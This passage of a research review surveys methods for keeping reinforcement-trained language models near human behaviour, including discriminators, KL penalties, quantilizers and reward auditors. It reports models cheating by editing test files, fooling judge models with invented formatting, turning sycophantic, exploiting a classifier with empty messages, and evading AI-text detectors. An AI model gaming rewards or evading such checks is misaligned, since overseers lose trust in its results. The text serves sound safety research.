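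The extra length could also have raised the adversarial student's scores, since language models used as judges often favour long answers. Chi and colleagues also picked the version of each student that GPT-4o scored highest, as long as its answers weren't unacceptably long. The annotators' preferences make it less likely that the improvement was only an artefact of the judge.

A toy example in the paper shows how the method affects variety. The teacher outputs a number from 0 to 9, and its distribution has several separate peaks, while the student can produce only one peak. Fine-tuning spreads the student's output across all the teacher's peaks, whereas adversarial training concentrates it on those the student can match well. The paper presents this as an advantage for a small student, because it can't copy everything. It would be a disadvantage if the peaks represented different groups of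 human writers.

Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with two of the same students, again using GPT-5-Chat's answers as the real data. Three other language models acted as judges. The table shows averages over four test sets. A score of 50 again means that the student's answer is as good as the reference.

| Student and judge | Before distillation | Fine-tuning | Adversarial | Adversarial with pool |
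|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, judged by Qwen2.5 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen, judged by Qwen3.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen, judged by Gemma | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama, judged by Qwen2.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama, judged by Qwen3.5 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama, judged by Gemma | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool improved the average by 1.0 to 2.0 points and helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. The judges graded the same answers, so these results aren't independent, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The advantage of the original adversarial method over fine-tuning varied much more. For the Qwen student, it was 1.9 points according to one judge and 0.1 according to another.

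Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator scored GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student's fresh answer to the same prompt. Over the adversarial phase of one run, the average was 89% without the pool and 90% with it. If the student had matched GPT-5-Chat, the figure would have settled at 50%. So the discriminator gave useful feedback even though the student's answers never came close to being hard to tell apart from its teacher's. Testing whether a model's text is human-like therefore requires measuring how recognisable it still is, because better answers don't show this.

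### Questions and answers that never pass for real

Wu, Wang and Yao trained a model to write both questions and answers, and measured how recognisable both remained. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct serves as both generator and discriminator. As the generator, it receives four examples from a benchmark's training set and writes a new question with its answer. As the discriminator, it receives a question and answer and replies "Real" or "Fake". D is the probability it gives to "Real" divided by the combined probability of the two words. The real examples, about 7,500 in school mathematics, 1,100 in science and 120 in Python programming, came from existing benchmarks rather than a teacher model.

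The model became better at solving the benchmarks' test problems, even though it received no separate reward for correct answers. In mathematics, its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 72.7%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary fine-tuning and 69.8% for the best of the other methods tested. It also did best in science, at 53.0%, and in programming, at 75.1%. The margins of error were between 1 and 2 points, so only the lead in mathematics is clear. Using separate models for the two roles gave similar accuracy but took about twice as much computation.

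After training, the model could easily recognise the generated mathematics problems. Before training, it rated both real and generated problems about 99% likely to be real. After one round, its average rating for generated problems fell below 20%. In the fourth round, real problems averaged 94% and generated ones 7%. Wu, Wang and Yao prove that the generator would match the real examples exactly if training converged and the model had unlimited capacity, but these figures are far from that result.

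The researchers could see no pattern that marked the generated problems as machine-written. In the samples they print, however, all the real solutions begin with "A:", and neither of the two solutions generated in the fourth round does. The missing prefix can't be the whole explanation, because one of these two still got a score of 91%. But it shows how a discriminator could rely on a formatting error unrelated to whether a person might have written the question.

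Training still helped because the update compared generated problems with each other, so a problem rated 10% likely to be real counted as a success when compared with one rated 1%. The scores apparently also reflected quality to some extent. Wu, Wang and Yao had the trained model write eight times as many mathematics problems as they needed and kept the highest-rated eighth. Adding about 30,000 of these to the real training set raised a smaller model's accuracy from 57.2% to 59.7%. Adding the same number of unfiltered problems from the untrained model lowered it to 54.3%. The gain may have come from the better generator, the filter or both.

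They also argue that the model avoided mode collapse. By the fourth round, 28% of its mathematics problems began with "A bakery", but only 1.25% began with "A bakery makes cupcakes", so the problems diverged after their opening words, which rules out a collapse to a few identical problems. The untrained model's openings were similarly repetitive. But Wu, Wang and Yao don't say what share of the real problems are about bakeries. Unless it is close to 28%, adversarial training has failed to correct an obvious difference.

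### A task reward with human answers

Damani and colleagues provide the most direct test on text of whether the method improves performance on a task without the drift. Their bug-fixing and story tasks are the most relevant, since people wrote those samples. The demonstrations for the arithmetic puzzle came from o4-mini, so that task tests for cheating rather than resemblance to people.

The reward is the product of the task score and the discriminator's score D, not their sum, so a failing output earns 0 and a passing one earns D. This avoids the weakness of −ln(1 − D), because a passing answer that is certainly machine-made also earns nothing. If the discriminator were perfect, training would settle only when every passing answer the model still used had the same D. The model's passing answers would then occur in the same proportions as those in the human sample. This result requires a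 pass-or-fail task reward. If one answer could earn 100 and another only 1, the first would earn more even with a D of 2%.

Multiplying the scores made little difference for bug fixes but a large one for the puzzle, where the model could cheat by altering the test file. When Damani and colleagues added the scores instead, a model could still collect the reward for passing after the discriminator had learned to recognise the cheat. With multiplication, cheating rose around the 30th step and soon fell back to almost nothing. They attribute this to the discriminator learning to treat the cheat as a sign of machine writing once it became common. Accuracy on the real task rose from 20% to 60%. A KL penalty to a fine-tuned copy did not prevent cheating at either strength they tried, and the model cheated more than 96% of the time.

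When the human data were bug fixes, the model trained with the combined reward made edits about as small as the programmers' own. A model trained only to pass the tests tended to rewrite the program from scratch, although it was instructed not to. Edit size objectively measures one way in which a fix can be human-like, but it doesn't measure others, such as whether the new lines use names and structures that a programmer would choose.

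For stories, the task reward came from a language model that compared each story with a human one. Judged by GPT-5.5, which played no part in training, the model won 2% of comparisons with human stories before training and 22% after training with the combined reward. Training on the task reward alone did marginally better but made the stories much more alike. More than half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, which almost none of the other systems' stories were. The discriminator kept the model's mix of styles much closer to that of the human stories.

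Damani and colleagues measured this closeness by having GPT-5.5 label 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre, pacing and amount of dialogue. They didn't tune the features to suit their method, but several resemble the descriptions of plot, style and tone that the discriminator received in training. So the test shows that the model learned to match people on the kind of broad features it was rewarded for matching. A new discriminator given the complete stories might still identify most of the model's stories from their sentences.

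People might be able to tell the model's output from human work, but none of the experiments described here tested this. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the training was short. A larger model might copy human writing more closely, but it might also find more ways to earn the task reward. Damani and colleagues say their engineering effort reduced the instability of joint training but did not eliminate it.

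*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) proposes a discriminator that compares expert and model answers on features the developers choose. Its scores can either train the model or pick the best of several finished answers. The second option avoids the instability of training the model and discriminator together, because it leaves the model unchanged. However, it can only choose among answers the model already gives, and the model must write several answers for every one it delivers.

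## Other ways to keep outputs near human ones

Many alternatives to the discriminator avoid training a second network alongside the model. Some keep the model close to a distribution whose probabilities are known. Others use only human-written text, or look for reward hacking directly instead of judging whether outputs are human-like.

### A penalty computed from known probabilities

The usual alternative is a KL penalty to a reference model, which can assign a probability to any token the model in training writes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard calculation, which multiplies the difference between the two models' log probabilities at each token by a penalty weight, λ. If the model in training gave a token a probability of 60% and the reference model gave it 20%, the penalty is λ ln 3, or about 1.1λ. The sum of these differences over an answer is the log ratio that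 a discriminator would estimate if it compared the model in training with the reference model instead of with people.

The penalty can be calculated exactly for any text, without training a discriminator alongside the model. But if the reference model already overuses a phrase, the new model can keep overusing it without penalty, and it is penalized for using an ordinary idiom that the reference model rarely writes. The reference model also rules out almost nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a zero probability under the reference would forbid a text altogether, but that language models usually give every token some probability. The penalty for a text that no person would write may therefore be large, but it is still finite.

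A commenter in the forum thread *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suspects that the KL penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, preventing gibberish but still allowing "long beautiful paragraphs" that lead naturally to reward hacking. The arithmetic supports this. If a model always adopts a plan that the reference model would choose once in 1,000 times, that choice adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the penalty. If the model then carries out the plan exactly as the reference model would, the penalty grows no further. The same is true of the log ratio from a perfect discriminator.

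### What an imitator fails to rule out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that the penalty becomes unreliable when the reference model has only learned to imitate people. Suppose people never give a certain answer and the reference model gives it once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence from people to the reference model is only 0.001, so training on human text barely corrects the mistake. But the divergence in the other direction, which is the one that matters for safety, is infinite. A new model that copies the reference model exactly has the same infinite divergence from people and receives no penalty.

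Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weighs every program that might have produced the human behaviour. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its initial weight, and programs that predict badly lose weight. For any program that predicts people well, there is a second that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then does whatever earns the most reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second program starts with about a millionth of the first one's weight. Past data cannot lower that ratio, because the two programs make the same predictions until the event. An agent that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 13.9 nats, however long it continues.

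Simple unprecedented events become scarcer as the amount of human data grows, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, in which the agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent received more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Mixtral was also the reference model. A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune, because the agent either ignored it once it found a high-reward strategy or never learned anything. They instead built the agent so that its total KL divergence over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a limit of 10 or 20.

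With a budget of 20, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent's first few empty messages used much of the budget, but later ones used very little, because Mixtral predicted more empty turns once there had been several. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. With a budget of 10, it managed to send empty messages only part of the time. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the untrained model's teaching to the agent's 89% of the time with the budget of 20 and 85% with the budget of 10.

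A budget of 10 corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues suspect that an even smaller share of real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence, but they didn't count. Web text includes plenty of broken transcripts with blank turns, so Mixtral may have modeled its data more accurately than they suppose. Either way, a low average divergence per token gives little assurance about a long conversation. When they lengthened the conversation without raising the budget, silences became no rarer, and with the larger budget they became more frequent.

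As they acknowledge, the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem relies on a strategy being simple because it maximises reward, but the silent strategy was simple for other reasons. Real language models are also far from the idealised imitator.

A discriminator that keeps learning would solve part of this problem, because once silent teachers became common, it would have many examples to compare with human teachers. It would help much less after an unprecedented event, because the human sample would contain nothing comparable.

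Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. With high probability, any agent within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the real person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at a useful scale.

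Changing the measure of distance doesn't help if the new measure doesn't depend on how rare an answer is. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. In the earlier example with four answers, people gave the highly rewarded fourth answer 0.01% of the time. A limit of 0.1 on this distance would let a model give that answer 10.01% of the time, and would still allow 10% if people never gave it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only reward-maximising actions become more probable, even if the reference is a perfect copy of people.

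Replies to the paper in the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* mostly question the goal, and none disputes the theorem. One commenter objects that the plan stops working when someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another thinks rewards extend to new situations better than behaviour does, since people would reward a cure for malaria even if it was reached by steps they would never have taken. Both objections apply equally to a discriminator. A third commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial images, in which tiny changes fool a classifier, and suggests checking that text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole.

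### Moving the reference, or dropping it

Not all cutting-edge language models still use a KL penalty to a predictive model, although Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they all did. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while Kimi's developers kept it for stability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without the penalty, the training objective does not refer to the original model, so only the limits of the training procedure keep the new model near it.

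The KL penalty can also be too weak to counteract the reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes models rewarded for their own certainty, whose answers became shorter and less varied. A small KL penalty delayed this collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but didn't prevent it. Only one penalty weight was tested, so a stronger penalty might have done more. Miao and colleagues argue that penalising every token also restricts harmless changes. They penalise an answer only for lying far from a fine-tuned model's typical answers in the reward model's internal representation, where reward-hacked answers consistently stood out.

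Ackermann and colleagues replace the penalty with gradient regularisation. They suspect that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks, where a small change to the model produces a large change in reward. Penalising the size of the gradient steers training towards flatter regions, where the reward tends to be more accurate. In one test, a judge model graded answers to school mathematics problems. The table shows the true accuracy of 1.5-billion-parameter models under that judge and under a fixed rule.

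| Training | Accuracy with a judge model | Accuracy with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, models trained against the judge learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty prevented the worst of this. Under the fixed rule, which was much harder to exploit, the penalty gave no benefit and reduced a smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. This explains why developers with reliable checks have dropped it. Gradient regularisation doesn't compare outputs with human text. It can prevent drift that comes from exploiting a sharp peak in the reward, but it would not affect a strange habit that earns a steady reward. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that it could favour a reward that is flat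 and wrong.

Other methods keep a KL penalty but change the reference model during training. Ackermann and colleagues test "reference resets", which periodically replace the reference model with the current one. On a summarising task, resets raised one small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, measures the divergence from whichever recent copy of the model wrote the training answers. This suits systems in which many copies write answers while another trains, and it needs no separate reference model.

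Resetting the reference may make training more accurate, but the penalty then limits only how far the model moves in each round, not how far it moves in total. Ackermann and colleagues show that several rounds of resets have the same optimum as keeping the original reference and dividing the penalty weight by the number of rounds. In the four-answer example, with the human distribution as the first reference and λ = 2, the fourth answer's share is 0.65% after one round, 27% after two and 95% after three.

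### Predicting what people wrote

Arbital's page on human-imitators calls likelihood training "retrodiction". The system outputs a probability distribution over answers, and its score is the log probability it gave to the answer a person wrote. No judge evaluates the system's own answers during training, so the system cannot raise its score by fooling one.

Training by likelihood also discourages the hidden messages that a discriminator can miss. Suppose a system trained this way to produce pictures of cats gives half of its probability to pictures with hidden messages. That leaves only half for ordinary pictures, which lowers its log-likelihood on every human example by ln 2, or about 0.69. People never produce pictures with hidden messages, so giving them probability can only lower the system's score. The correction is weak for rare faults, because a message in one picture out of 1,000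 lowers the score by only about 0.001 per example.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. Both also worked on the paper about KL penalties. The two positions are consistent because an imitator may give a disastrous action a one-in-a-million chance and almost never take it, while a system that maximises reward has a reason to look for that action.

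Arbital lists two disadvantages. The first is that a person's answers may be easy to imitate even when their probabilities can't be calculated efficiently. This matters less for language models, which calculate the probability of every token as they write. The second is that it is hard to tell from the score whether an imitation is good in absolute terms. Arbital's example is Sudoku, but the score is easy to judge for a puzzle with one solution that people always find, because a perfect model would score exactly 0. For an essay question, an average log probability of −200 could be excellent or poor, depending on how much people's essays vary, and a good discriminator would show which it is.

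In the early forum discussions, one participant claimed that predicting the next letter a person would type is, in theory, exactly equivalent to the adversarial method. This is correct if the data are unlimited, the model can represent the human distribution exactly and there is no task reward, because both methods then reach their optimum when the model matches the human distribution.

The claim fails for a model that can't match people. Suppose people give answers A and B equally often, and a limited model can either give A every time or give A, B and a garbled mixture of the two a third of the time each. Likelihood training rules out the first option, because B would have a probability of zero, and favors the second, which has a penalty of 0.41. Adversarial training with the log ratio favors the first option, which has a penalty of 0.69, because the garbled answer in the second would carry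 an infinite penalty.

A task reward makes the difference much larger. The obvious way to combine the reward with likelihood training is to add λ times the average log probability of the human answers. The best model then gives each answer probability λp/(c − R), where p is the answer's human share, R is its task reward and c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the four-answer example, the fourth answer's share is 88% at λ = 1 and 76% at λ = 2, compared with 27% and 0.65% under the discriminator's log ratio. The likelihood term only requires the ordinary answers to keep some probability. At λ = 1 they become seven to nine times rarer, a small loss next to a reward of 10.

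So likelihood training is probably the better way to train a model to imitate people, but adding it to a task reward is a poor way to stop a model from exploiting rare answers.

### Choosing among human answers

The simplest way to guarantee that a person could have written an answer is to have a person write it. In his October 2015 post, Armstrong suggested asking online users to submit answers and letting the AI pick the best. If the AI was off, the system would pick one at random. For some questions, the list of answers already exists. An AI that names the stock most likely to rise can choose from a list of 1,000 stocks, each of which has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being picked at random. Ryan Carey replied that the AI could work out its own solution and then choose the human proposal closest to it.

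This removes the need for a discriminator, but the AI's choice can still do harm. Suppose one submission in 100,000 manipulates its reader, and the AI's scoring overrates manipulation. A random pick would be manipulative 0.001% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 submissions would be manipulative about 1% of the time. In general, picking from n independent submissions can make any kind of bad answer at most n times as likely. Each choice from a list of 1,000 also carries about 10 bits of information, so a long series of harmless choices could together convey something dangerous, as in jessicata's stock-trading example.

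A quantilizer applies the same limit to a whole distribution. It samples at random from the best fraction of the answers people would give, instead of giving the best answer it can find. Taylor studied the idea in 2016, and Cohen and colleagues describe it as closely related to the KL penalty.

A quantilizer can sample only from the best 1% of human answers, ranked by task reward. Each answer in this group becomes 100 times as likely as before, because the group's probabilities must now add up to 100% instead of 1%, and every other answer gets a probability of zero. Any set of bad answers therefore becomes at most 100 times as likely, even if all of them rank at the top and nobody knows they are bad. If people give a catastrophic answer once in a million times, the quantilizer gives it at most once in 10,000.

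The cap doesn't depend on how large the rewards are. In the four-answer example, the quantilizer gives the fourth answer 1% of the time and the third answer 99% of the time, for an average task reward of 3.07. If the fourth answer's reward doubled to 20, its share would still be 1%, whereas under the log ratio at λ = 2 its share would rise to 49%. With the original rewards, the log ratio at λ = 2 gives an average task reward of 1.81, lower than the quantilizer's.

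The 100-fold cap doesn't protect against harms that are already common. If 1% of human answers are bad and all of them rank highest, every answer from the quantilizer is bad. The cap also multiplies over repeated decisions, so three decisions in a row could make a bad sequence a million times as likely. To prevent this, the quantilizer has to rank complete plans instead of single decisions. It also can't do much better than people, since a solution that people find once in a million attempts would appear at most once in 10,000. If a language model stands in for the human distribution, the cap applies to that model's probabilities. A behaviour to which the model wrongly gives some probability, like the silent teacher, can then become 100 times as likely.

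### Penalising the situations a system reaches

A system can stay close to normal behaviour at every step and still end up in an abnormal state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a simulated insulin controller that was also rewarded for saving money. At any given glucose level, it gave only slightly less insulin than a trusted controller, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. A KL penalty on the controller's actions stays small in this case. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which is how often each system takes each action in each state.

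Like Ho and Ermon, they use a discriminator to estimate the difference, in this case between the new system and the trusted one. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio of the two frequencies instead of its logarithm. If the new system takes an action in some state 10,000 times as often as the trusted one, the ratio is 10,000 but its logarithm is only 9.2. They prove that the chi-squared version gives a lower limit on how much the true objective improves if the reward correlates with that objective under the trusted system's behaviour.

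In the insulin simulation, the trusted controller's true score was −72.6 (in thousands; higher is better). Training with no penalty gave −599, the usual KL penalty gave −73.4, and the chi-squared penalty on states and actions gave −47.6. Training directly on the true objective gave −43.4. Occupancy penalties also did best in simulations of traffic and a pandemic and in a small grid world. The penalty scores are for the best of several penalty strengths, chosen using the true objective, which a developer would not normally have.

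The evidence from language models is more limited. When a chatbot gives one reply to one prompt, penalising its actions is equivalent to penalising its occupancy measure, so Laidlaw and colleagues calculated the penalty directly from token probabilities, without a discriminator. The model scored 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 9.16 with no penalty, while the reference model scored 16.37. They expect action penalties and occupancy-measure penalties to produce different results in systems that hold long conversations or use tools, where early actions change what the system encounters later.

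### Detecting the exploit itself

A classifier can also detect reward hacking, regardless of whether a person wrote the text. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a "Hacker" model to earn high scores from a frozen reward model, and an "Auditor" to detect the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activations instead of the text. The Auditor learns from answers that people preferred, labelled as genuine, and from Hacker answers labelled as exploits because they score higher than the preferred answer and differ from the rejected one in an unusual direction. The Hacker loses reward when the Auditor detects an exploit, so both improve together.

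Beigi and colleagues then freeze the Auditor and train a new model. They multiply each answer's reward by the square or cube of the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine. With the square, an answer rated 20% likely to be genuine keeps 4% of its reward. They also keep a KL penalty. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer because the user disagrees.

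| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code tests | Code problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three kinds of exploit much more than the KL penalty did, and the model also solved more code problems. But cheating on tests was still almost five times as common as before reinforcement learning.

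The Auditor's accuracy is somewhat unclear. In one test, it wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine answers and missed 5% to 9% of exploits. In another, it ranked a random genuine answer above a random exploit only 82% of the time on average, which is too low to be consistent with those error rates if both tests used the same examples. Presumably some exploits are much harder to detect than others. An Auditor trained on sycophancy recognised padding fairly well, and vice versa, but transfer to or from code cheating was little better than chance.

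Freezing the Auditor is also a risk, because Chi and colleagues' student learned to exploit a frozen discriminator. Beigi and colleagues argue that training against a Hacker makes their Auditor robust. Their results support this for the exploits they tested, though a longer run might turn up one that the Hacker missed. The method needs access to a reward model's activations, and a fixed rule has none. It also doesn't flag text that no person would write, as long as the text seems to deserve its reward.

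### The methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | What it measures | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | A human sample and a second network in training | Estimated log ratio of human to model text | Rare texts, undetected differences, unstable training |
| KL penalty | A frozen reference model | Exact log ratio to the reference model | Behaviour the reference wrongly allows |
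| Gradient regularisation | An extra gradient calculation | How sharply the reward changes | Flat but wrong rewards; no link to human text |
| Likelihood training | Human answers | Probability given to those answers | Rare inhuman outputs, especially with a task reward |
| Choosing from human answers | People to answer, and a way to rank answers | Rank among the submissions | Bad answers that rank highly; no solution beyond the list |
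| Quantilizer (top 1%) | Many samples of human answers, and a ranking | Rank within the human distribution | Common harms, repeated decisions, a poor model of people |
| Occupancy penalty | Records of a trusted system and a discriminator | How often the system takes each action in each state | States that omit the danger; discriminator untested on language |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | A reward model's activations and a Hacker | Whether an answer exploits the reward model | Exploits the Hacker never found |

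## Differences the discriminator cannot detect

An adversarial penalty can only correct differences between human and machine text that the discriminator can detect. Current detectors can detect many of them, at least in text from models not trained to evade detection.

### How recognisable machine text is

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages from each of four language models. Pangram, a commercial product, was the best detector. It wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the machine passages. GPTZero, another commercial detector, wrongly flagged up to 2.4% and missed up to 7%. The only open-source detector was trained on text from GPT-2, a much older model, and wrongly flagged between 31%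 and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

These figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off for each genre using the same passages they tested it on. Pangram's best cut-off ranged from a score of 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. But on medium and long passages, Pangram also made almost no errors when its cut-offs were set in other ways.

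Some people can spot machine-written text about as well as the best automatic detectors. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people read 300 non-fiction articles, half of them machine-written. Four readers who never used language models for writing did little better than chance, catching 57% of the machine articles but also flagging about 52% of the human ones. The majority vote of five readers who often used the models for writing was wrong on one of the 300 articles. These five looked for overused words such as "crucial", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions.

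In live conversation, people do much worse. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, participants chose it as the person 73% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a similar test in Finnish with 36 participants. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models took part in group discussions, and some of the models passed for human. *Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier online game in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of games against a bot.

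Text that fools people in a chat may still be easy for software to recognise. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiments. The original participants had picked the human in 54.6% of these pairs, while GPTZero, an AI-text detector, did so in 89.4%. When the AI systems had a persona, accuracy fell from 69% to 40% for the participants and from 96% to 59% for the language model Claude Opus 4.6, but hardly changed for GPTZero. The newer judges may have had an advantage because their training data could have included similar AI output.

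The newest study, *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), tested general-purpose language models on 36,427 documents. With a simple prompt, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram, made by a company that employs one of the paper's authors, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged none. On a smaller sample, accuracy at judging who wrote the prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. A discriminator that starts as a copy of a recent model should therefore be much more skilled at the outset than those in the experiments described earlier.

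Most of these tests used text that was entirely human or entirely machine-written. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, collected more than 350 texts from 99 people, most of them written with a language model's help, and recorded who had written each word. Detectors often did well under one definition of AI-generated text and badly under another. Some definitions depend on whether a person produced the passage, and others on whether it resembles human writing. The adversarial penalty should depend on resemblance, but the discriminator is trained on labels that record who produced the text. If a model writes "Thank you for your help" as often as people do, its copies are labelled "machine", but the best estimate of the probability that a machine wrote any given copy is 50%.

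### Detectors that a model trains against

A discriminator's accuracy at the start of adversarial training is a poor guide to its accuracy at the end, because training rewards the model for removing whatever identifies its text. Even tools that only reword machine text to seem human can defeat some detectors. In Russell and colleagues' study, GPTZero caught 77% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, but only 47% of a second set that had been reworded this way. The majority vote of five expert readers caught 97% of the first set and all of the second. However, one of the experts, who had caught at least 87% of the articles by earlier models, caught only 17% of o1-pro's and none of the reworded ones. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author.

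The discriminator's accuracy can also stay high throughout training. The discriminators trained by Ma and colleagues and by Wu, Wang and Yao could still recognise most of the model's output at the end, which shows that it still differed from human text.

Low accuracy at the end is harder to interpret. The model's text may have become human-like, or the discriminator may have stopped finding differences that another judge would notice. A developer can check by training a new discriminator from scratch on the final output, or by asking expert readers. If either can still tell the model's text from human text, the first discriminator was missing a difference. Even if neither can, the text may still differ in a way that none of the judges can detect.

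Yudkowsky (2016) raised the opposite worry while discussing how to check whether a simulation of a person's brain is faithful. He suspected that an equally capable adversary might always find some difference, however trivial, so the test would reject good simulations along with bad ones. He thought this was probably fixable, though perhaps not easily. For a language model, the same problem would mean a penalty that never disappears and gives little indication of whether the remaining differences matter.

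### When human and machine text are nearly the same

The error rates above depend on the cut-off, but a common measure called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher machine score than a randomly chosen human-written one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5.

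However good the detector, its AUROC has an upper limit that depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. Since no event can differ in probability by more than TV, the share of machine texts the detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV, wherever the cut-off is. A detector that wrongly flags a share x of human texts therefore catches at most x + TV of the machine texts, and of course never more than all of them. Averaging this limit over every x from 0 to 1 gives the highest possible AUROC:

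1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.1, the limit is 0.595, so even a perfect judge would do only slightly better than guessing. At a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.875.

Text from current models is much further from human text than this. Pangram caught 99.5% of product reviews written by Claude Opus 4 and wrongly flagged 0.5% of human ones. The difference is 99 percentage points, so the total variation distance (TV) between the two sets of reviews is probably about 0.99 or higher. The limit would matter only if adversarial training worked far better than it has so far.

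A judge who receives many texts from the same source can do much better. Suppose people answer "yes" to a certain kind of question 50% of the time and the model does so 60% of the time, which is a TV of 0.1. With one answer, the best judge identifies the source 55% of the time. With 100 answers to separate questions, the judge can expect about 50 "yes" answers from people and about 60 from the model. Guessing "model" whenever the count is above 55 is right about 84% of the time. With 400 answers and a cut-off of 220, it is right about 98% of the time. Accuracy improves because the expected gap between the counts grows in proportion to the number of answers, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

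The discriminator usually scores one text at a time, but it learns from thousands, so it can pick up small differences. In this example, its best estimate of the probability that an answer is human is 45% for "yes" and 56% for "no". With the log ratio as the reward, "yes" gets a penalty of 0.18 and "no" gets a bonus of 0.22, which pushes the model back towards 50%. If the discriminator has enough examples to estimate the difference accurately, it can therefore correct a habit that is too slight to identify any single answer.

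A model can be unsafe even if the total variation (TV) distance between its answers and people's is small. If a model behaves exactly like people except that once in 10,000 times it gives a disastrous answer that people never give, the TV distance is 0.0001. No detector could then have an AUROC above 0.5001, so the model would seem almost perfectly human by this measure.

### Failures too rare to learn from

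The discriminator may never learn to penalise an answer that the model gives with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because it rarely receives an example. The chance that a batch of 1,000 answers includes it at least once is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. A 95% chance would require a batch of about 30,000.

Even when the answer appears, training does little to teach the discriminator to recognise it. If the discriminator rates the answer 50% likely to be human, its loss on that example is 0.69. Averaged over everything the model writes, that adds only 0.00007 per answer, much less than the discriminator could cut from its loss by getting slightly better at recognising a common turn of phrase. It may still catch a rare failure that resembles a more common one, such as a new version of a cheat it already recognises.

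The problem partly corrects itself if the rare answer earns a high task reward. Training then makes the answer more common, so the discriminator gets more examples of it. This happened in Damani and colleagues' arithmetic puzzle, where the cheat spread and then almost disappeared.

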